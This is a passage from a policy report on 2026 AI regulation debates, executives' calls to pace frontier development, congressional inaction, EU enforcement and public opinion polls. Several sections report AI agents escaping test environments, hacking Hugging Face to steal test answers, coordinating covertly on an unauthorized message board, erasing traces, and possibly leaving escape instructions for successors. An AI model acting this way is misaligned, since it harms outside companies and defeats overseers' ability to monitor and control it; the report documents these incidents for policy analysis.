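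Hassabis' plan is less strict at first. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would initially choose whether to submit a model, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Most board members would be independent. The 30-day period matches the one in the June order, so Hassabis may have been building on the government's system.

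Altman's forum resembles the international authority he proposed in 2023 for future systems only. By 2026 OpenAI wanted a federal body to evaluate the strongest existing models, so it favored a wider scope of regulation than before, though Altman still resisted approvals in the United States. That resistance seems hard to reconcile with a forum that could deny uncertified companies access to markets. He might answer that the forum would also bind foreign competitors, while an American rule would slow only American companies.

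Axios describes the main disagreement as whether the government should be the sole final referee, and says that Amodei wants an agency with blocking powers from the first day. His position is closer to Hassabis's than that suggests, because Amodei would let authorized private organizations do the testing, and Anthropic wrote that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it later. The widest difference on state law was between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supported preempting state rules on frontier safety once Congress had passed a comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

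All three plans could lead to regulatory capture. Axios points out that large labs already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to deal with certification, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Amodei's revenue and spending tests would exempt most small companies. The risk is greater under Hassabis' plan because the testing body would be paid for by the companies it tests, though an independent majority on its board would reduce it.

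Three days after Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). That was too soon for Hassabis' essay to have inspired the plan. A contributor to Lawfare had proposed a body modelled on FINRA in April, and Google had adopted the structure in its own policy framework in June. Google may therefore have influenced the administration, but it was not the first to suggest the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported on 21 July that the proposal was gaining support and questioned whether it was a good idea.

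Other executives saw more danger in restricting AI than in spreading it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued on 24 July that open models give defenders more tools against cyberattacks. Four days later Zuckerberg argued that widely available superintelligence would protect against control by a few companies and governments. Both had commercial reasons to say so, but the concern about concentrated power was reasonable. Amodei shared it, and had named AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power.

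### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

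The signatories mainly feared that AI systems would begin to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. This was partly a forecast, but it started from a fact Anthropic had disclosed in June, that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software. A lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so the signatories wanted a way for all the labs to slow down together and check that the others were doing so.

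A security breach a week earlier had made the request more urgent. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did so to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI had connected it to the test. Nobody had told the models to break in, and they harmed a real company, unlike in the staged blackmail test of 2025.

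Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training afterwards. Axios reports that he told journalists at the Capitol the next week that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. He wanted the government, rather than any single company, to hold any power to decide when to slow down. In May 2025, by contrast, he had warned senators mainly about rules that would slow America down.

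The economic case against a slowdown was strong. According to Axios, about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and American officials feared that China would catch up. The statement asked only for preparation, which avoided both problems for the moment and made it easier to sign. It did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would order it.

### The charge of warning while selling

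By early June critics had noticed that the companies' warnings coincided with their business plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* listed the dates. On 1 June Anthropic filed confidential papers for a public share sale, about a week after investors had reportedly valued it at $965 billion. In the same period it published a paper calling for a coordinated "slowdown or pause". OpenAI filed its own papers on 8 June, the day that Altman and Pachocki called for a body able to slow AI down. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amodei said the next day that the risks were "clearly here". Both companies were also giving away extra use of their coding tools to attract developers.

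Neither company answered The Next Web's request for comment. The publication suggested that they might sincerely want rules that would bind their competitors equally. It also gave the opposite view, that companies lose nothing by issuing warnings, which might serve as "reputational insurance" if something went wrong.

Amodei had addressed part of the charge in his June essay. He rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needed better marketing. People were worried, he wrote, because they correctly saw real risks. He considered it his duty to keep describing those risks. This answers the complaint that he talked about danger too much, but it does not explain why Anthropic released a stronger model while he believed early government action was at least a year behind the technology. The employees gave the usual explanation in their statement, that competition prevents any lab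 from stopping alone.

That explanation is plausible for a long halt but less convincing for a short delay, because Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview off general sale for two months without falling behind. Warnings can also harm the company that issues them. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview helped persuade officials that such models were dangerous, it contributed to the loss of the company's two best products for more than two weeks, shortly after it had filed to sell shares. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have described its models in less alarming terms.

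OpenAI's conduct in late July fits the promotional reading better. Altman was talking with the White House about ways to slow AI development, but Axios reports that in those meetings he mainly previewed what Astra, OpenAI's next and most powerful family of models, could do.

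## September to December 2026: executives ask for rules and Congress delays

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all agreed in public that AI development should slow down. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models by early December, which suggests that executives' words do not determine how urgently it regulates.

Congress is usually slow, so twelve weeks without a law proves little on its own. But ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that lawmakers and the White House moved fast during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. Better evidence comes from who did act that autumn, when, and what reason they gave.

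### GPT-6 Astra and the call for a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and presented it as a "generational leap" towards AGI, which it defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Five days after the release, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

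Altman had once called GPT-4 "the dumbest model" that people would ever have to use again. OpenAI usually played down its current models in this way, but it did not do so with Astra. The autumn of 2026 is therefore a cleaner test than 2023, because lawmakers could no longer take comfort in claims that current models were weak.

Warnings also came from inside the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment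 for superintelligence".

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as saying he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so safety work could keep up. He also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate to expect a substantial biological risk in two to three years, and in 2024 Anthropic had urged governments to act within eighteen months.

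His plan had three steps, which he restated in November. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a lab with employee-level access. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis also agreed. Zuckerberg disagreed, saying that each lab should set its own pace. The four who agreed had endorsed the general idea but no particular bill, which mattered once Congress began to discuss details.

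### How Washington answered

President Trump led the opposition. Two days after the essay, he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Vice President JD Vance was cautious about new oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given the administration's main reason on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

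House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. He told CNN he wanted a "partnership" with the AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

Democrats were more receptive. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that House Democrats met in private to discuss AI, and that some asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, arranged an expert briefing for his colleagues. He and Trump ally Steve Bannon both spoke at a Washington AI conference, so worry about AI did not follow party lines exactly.

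Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, explained the delay this way: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, noted that Congress had not passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Their account fits the record. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

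Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the House and Senate to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The most promising effort in mid-September was bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry regulate itself.

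Two companies whose leaders had just agreed to slow down therefore disagreed about the one negotiation that might have produced a law. A senator who wanted to do what the executives asked would have received conflicting advice. This weakens the test somewhat, because the executives had warned Congress together but had not agreed on what to ask for. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) called consensus "elusive" on 15 September. Two weeks later Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The Commerce talks had still produced no law when Amodei published his next proposal at the end of November.

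### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

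The executives may have influenced the accord. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators, and he later noted that the steps advocated in the accord were similar to his own. But Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and those failures would have given the White House a reason to want evaluators anyway. Zuckerberg had not joined the call for a slowdown, yet he was at the White House and Meta signed. This suggests that the accord required little of anyone.

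Amodei told reporters that the signed promise was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. The text's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for a stricter system. In the short run, though, opponents of legislation could cite the promise as evidence that Washington had already acted.

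On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. He also promised not to "stifle" the technology, which he expected to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He had accepted, and even exaggerated, the companies' boldest description of their products, and concluded that government should not interfere. Altman's forecast of AGI had led senators to a similar conclusion in 2025. Lawmakers who believe AI is very powerful do not necessarily want to regulate it, particularly if they think a rival country is close behind.

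### Inquiries that began with incidents

On 10 August, before the executives spoke, House Democrats sent three letters about the summer's break-ins by AI agents. One asked Johnson for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The other two went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

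Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led the effort, and 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI. They asked what had caused the breaches, whether the companies had been negligent and which rules would prevent a repeat. These questions concern particular events, so members could have asked them even if no executive had given a speech about AI.

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had proposed a licensing law with Blumenthal in 2023, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in the week before the Associated Press report of 15 September. The incident thus prompted at least one senator from the president's party to act while its leaders were discouraging regulation. Hawley had distrusted large technology companies for years, which made him more willing to act than most senators.

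| Date in 2026 | Action | Apparent reason | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | House Democrats question OpenAI and Anthropic and ask for hearings | Agents' break-ins | None; the minority cannot issue subpoenas |
| 4 September | A statement from the New York Assembly asks labs to agree on a slower pace | Speed of AI development | None |
| Early to mid-September | Hawley investigates OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | An inquiry, with no new rule |
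| Mid-September | Some House Democrats ask Johnson to delay the recess | Recent warnings about AI | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | Safety failures, and perhaps the executives' call | Voluntary |

The idea of pacing was already circulating in politics when Amodei gave it wide publicity. The New York statement, which appears on a New York State Assembly (2026) page dated eight days before his essay, calls on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders can verify. It says the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than government could respond. The employees' statement in July had also used the word "pacing".

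The incident behind most of this activity was worse than it first seemed. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) uses two later technical reports, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, to describe how hundreds of agents worked together to escape their test environment in a series of incidents from May to July. They used a message board that nobody had authorized to share over 70,000 messages and files, and they tried to erase traces of their behaviour. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, so he had reason to choose the most alarming details, but the central event is not in dispute.

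Incidents and executives' statements are related causes. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as one reason to slow down, so his September message was partly a reaction to it. Lawmakers also depend on companies for much of what they know about incidents. Carson complains that METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI only on the company's terms and timetable, and wants a legal duty to report such events, including those in internal tests. Basu adds that a New York Times investigation found that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the hacking began. If so, the company's public descriptions left out information that legislators would have wanted.

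The incidents prompted questions and an investigation sooner than the speeches prompted anything, but neither produced a law. Johnson controlled whether the House held the hearing that Casar wanted. He had met Altman in June, called it a "very good, productive meeting" and spoken of a "light touch" framework. Altman could talk to the Speaker in private, but the members who wanted to question him under oath could not summon him. Party control explains that difference better than anything Altman said about his models.

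### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it he proposes five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to slow frontier AI development, including by blocking risky training. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he still thinks companies can build it safely.

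The newest element is the speed limit, which would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. People could test the new model during the wait. He wants to slow what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which each better model speeds up the work on its successor.

If a company needs six months to develop each model and does no work on the next one until the wait is over, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third. If AI cut the development time to one month, the same wait would triple the cycle. The rule would therefore slow companies fairly little at first and most when AI was advancing fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people would be most likely to lose control of it. The actual delay would be shorter because engineers could keep working with older models during the wait.

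Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait Amodei wants in law is four to six times longer than the one his company has accepted voluntarily. He could reasonably reply that a lab that waits alone loses ground, while a law would hold everyone back equally. But the gap makes Anthropic's conduct only weak evidence of how long a wait it would tolerate. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that autumn, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

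The plan also changes the scope of regulation. Earlier disputes were about whether a rule should cover models already on sale or only stronger future ones. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and one had not been released. Carson argues that the most dangerous models are now those that companies are still training and testing. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover them, whatever its threshold. Embedded evaluators and limits on training are meant to cover models before anyone outside the company can use them.

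Amodei had also become less willing to let federal law replace state laws. In June 2025 he accepted that a federal transparency standard could do so. In the November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with the new law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed on both points but thought Amodei's overall approach inadequate. In his view, Anthropic is encouraging other labs to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful.

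Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative National Review that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's charge is worth taking seriously because the law, like Anthropic's earlier proposals, would require the company to change less than its rivals. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and observes a waiting period. Officials who relied on the largest companies for help with the detailed rules might also come to see the industry's problems as those companies do.

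The companies' commercial plans add to the suspicion. In the leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. We can infer little about motive from that warning, since a prospectus is supposed to list risks and a company can be sued for leaving one out. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

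For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how industry could capture AI policy, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on American rules for general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels the experts named most often.

| Channel | What it involves | Experts naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
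| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Executives' descriptions of their models would most obviously influence regulation through agenda-setting, which nearly all the experts named. Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support for this. Within days of Amodei's essay, politicians and journalists across Washington were discussing whether to slow AI development. The events also fit information management, because OpenAI knew far more about its agents' behaviour than the members of Congress who sent it questions.

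These counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. Seventeen people cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy, and experts may notice public speeches more readily than private meetings. The interviews also took place before Trump returned to office and before companies began to call their current models dangerous. To measure influence directly, researchers would have to compare what companies requested with what drafters changed across many bills, including those on which companies disagreed.

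Still, the study makes Sacks's use of the term look narrow. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others, and less about the kind Sacks had in mind, strict rules that keep out competitors. By the experts' standard, the accord that Sacks praised in September looks more like capture than the law he attacked in December, because the accord left the companies to police themselves.

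OpenAI's proposals are also more open to the charge than Amodei's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI published in June specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Congress could therefore have removed state rules well before a working federal system replaced them. In September, Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

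OpenAI could answer that it wanted federal rules instead of many different state ones, and that it had supported mandatory federal testing in June. It also told Axios that it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, which governments did not yet require. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now led OpenAI's strategic futures work, admitted that the company had no such policy yet. But an audit in Massachusetts would have given outsiders some of the access that Altman endorsed a few days after Bores's complaint. OpenAI's reported lobbying on this issue did not match Altman's public message, which is some evidence that the message was not purely sincere.

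### The reply from the rest of the industry

Most large technology companies have played down fears about AI, which suggests that frightening lawmakers is not a profitable strategy for them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. When a New Yorker writer raised his fears about AI in 2023, Nvidia's Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical".

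Large technology companies also tended to oppose binding rules, as the disputes over SB 1047 and the state moratorium showed. Even Altman, who had warned of extinction, opposed requiring government approval when Cruz asked him about it in 2025. A company that mainly wanted regulation to hold back its rivals would probably have welcomed that requirement.

This reply refutes the claim that the industry as a whole invented extreme risk to win favourable rules, but it is a weaker defence of any single company. Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, so it might gain from strict rules even if Microsoft and Nvidia would lose. The best evidence in Amodei's favour is that his plan would keep states free to regulate and keep Anthropic liable for harm even if it obeyed federal law. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

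The capture argument is therefore a good reason to check who writes the tests, who pays the evaluators and which companies the law exempts, but not to reject every rule that an AI company supports, since most of these companies have wanted no binding rules at all.

### The midterm elections and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The change in control may affect regulation more than anything the executives did that autumn. The Democrats who could only write letters in August will chair committees, schedule hearings and issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and foresees hearings and subpoenas.

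AI became a prominent issue in the campaign. Candidates of both parties spoke about jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Like most of what senators had asked Altman about in 2023, these are present effects of AI, which voters can notice without having an opinion on superintelligence. Polls also found wide public support for slower AI development. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats' victory is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted the law Amodei described.

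Campaign money had less effect than the AI industry had probably hoped. According to Transformer, campaign groups funded by the industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well. Since AI was the deciding issue in few races, much of this may reflect which party each group's candidates belonged to. Even so, after November legislators had less reason to fear that supporting regulation would bring them well-funded opponents.

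Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. He has compared the voluntary accord to "a constitution", and Bessent's argument about China applies no matter who runs Congress. Amodei responds that export controls can preserve enough of America's lead to allow reasonable precautions. In September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it was willing to cooperate with China on safety in at least one respect.

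Executives who opposed restrictions were also talking to lawmakers. Huang, who has argued with Amodei all year about China and open models, privately briefed two House committees in early December and was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to a second article by Parekh. The new majority will hear both men and will have to choose between them on grounds other than expertise.

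### European powers that already existed

The European Union already had a law it could enforce. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the year.

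The investigations were again planned in response to incidents, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The executives' autumn warnings cannot explain the timing, because the date on which the Commission could use its powers had been fixed in 2024, long before Amodei's call. European lawmakers had written the Act while companies were asking them to regulate lightly and Altman was calling ChatGPT and GPT-4 limited.

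Europe's early start gave the Commission powers that Congress lacked, but those powers may not cover the companies' internal tests. Some lawyers argue that such tests fall under the Act's exemption for research. The drafters had settled, after long argument, how powerful a model must be before the strictest duties apply. If the lawyers are right, even a model far above that threshold could be exempt from those duties while its developer was testing it, and the agents broke out during such testing.

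## What the public came to believe and how leaders' forecasts turned out

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, and few trusted the people developing it. These opinions alone don't show that the leaders' warnings had reached the public, because people can want strict rules without knowing what today's models can do, and they can expect slow progress and still find it too fast. Surveys on three questions therefore need separate treatment: what people know about current models, how fast they expect AI to improve, and what they want done about it.

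### What people know about current models

Americans report having heard much more about AI than they had when ChatGPT appeared. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022 and 33% in 2023. About three in ten named a chatbot as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while 8% named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. 18% felt very or extremely confident about using a chatbot, and 51% did not use one.

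Few pollsters test whether people's beliefs about AI are correct. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes one such test, which had 20 true-or-false statements about AI's capabilities and uses. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence wrote the statements, and a polling firm put them to 1,547 adults. Only 16% got the 12 correct answers needed to pass. Someone guessing at random on every statement would have had about a 25% chance of passing, so either many people held false beliefs or many declined to guess. In Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, many people recognized common uses of AI, but fewer could identify all six in the test.

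Most of the 2,000 adults surveyed in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said they had a basic understanding or a working knowledge of the technology. But in another survey of 2,301 adults from August 2025, analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), 42% had never used a chatbot.

YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) comes closest to measuring what people think current AI can do. In July 2026 the firm asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI with humans on three kinds of questions.

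| Kind of question | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

People who used AI a lot were more likely to say it was better at all three. The split on complex reasoning looks out of date, because within two months OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But YouGov did not specify which AI or which humans, and a person who had tried only a free chatbot could reasonably have thought it worse than a good accountant. The answers suggest that many people underrated the best models, but don't establish by how much.

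### How fast people expect AI to improve

Asking people for numbers is a better way to learn what they expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened since. He found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI's progress. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

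Most polls ask whether people approve of the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026. In the survey, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". Earlier in the year, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that views of the pace leaned negative even among younger adults.

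The public therefore objected to the pace of AI progress while also underestimating it. These views are consistent, because someone who expects moderate progress can still think it too fast. So lawmakers can't read "too fast" as a forecast, or as a sign that voters have accepted the leaders' claim that much stronger systems are coming soon.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but they may think the risk is tiny. Someone could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" whether they put it at 1% or 30%.

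### What people want done

Support for rules is stronger and clearer. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The second result is more informative because the question included a drawback. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

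People were less sure who should act. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Yet only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said they could trust neither party to do a good job.

Executives fared worse, with 45% of adults telling the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Another 29% had not so much trust, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The question did not distinguish between leaders such as Altman and Amodei, so the results can't show whether a leader gains trust by warning about his own models.

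Wording changes the size of these results but not their direction. Roser compared five surveys and accepted only those that had recruited people at random. Opt-in polls, which anyone can join, can be very inaccurate. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so its exact percentages are less reliable. The table shows three of the surveys Roser compared.

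| Question | Pollster and dates, 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does more use of AI in daily life make you feel? | Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Is AI good or bad for society? | Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

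Few people in Pew's survey were mainly excited about AI, partly because the question offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Quinnipiac's wording produced almost four times as many positive answers. A politician could pick whichever poll better supported the claim that the public welcomed AI or hated it, but in all five polls more people gave negative answers than positive ones.

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Pew found twice as many Americans mainly concerned about AI as mainly excited. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Americans were therefore pessimistic about AI before most of them had heard of Altman or Amodei, though their pessimism grew a great deal while the two men were speaking publicly about it.

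### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In 2023 critics argued that the leaders' talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. An editorial in the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which discusses the editorial critically. The editorial called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, under a headline about focusing on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". The harms they and others had in mind included biased decisions about people, misinformation and sexual deepfakes.

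Some critics also questioned the leaders' motives. In an Undark opinion piece, one writer observed that the people who built and profited from AI were leading the call to worry about extinction, and suggested that this demanded much less of them than dealing with the immediate harms. On this view, Altman's request in 2023 that senators look beyond "current risks" would have been useful to OpenAI even if he meant it.

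The objection includes a testable claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not explain the results.

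Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, participants who read the existential headlines should rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines, with a p-value adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

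| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p under 0.01) | Not tested | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
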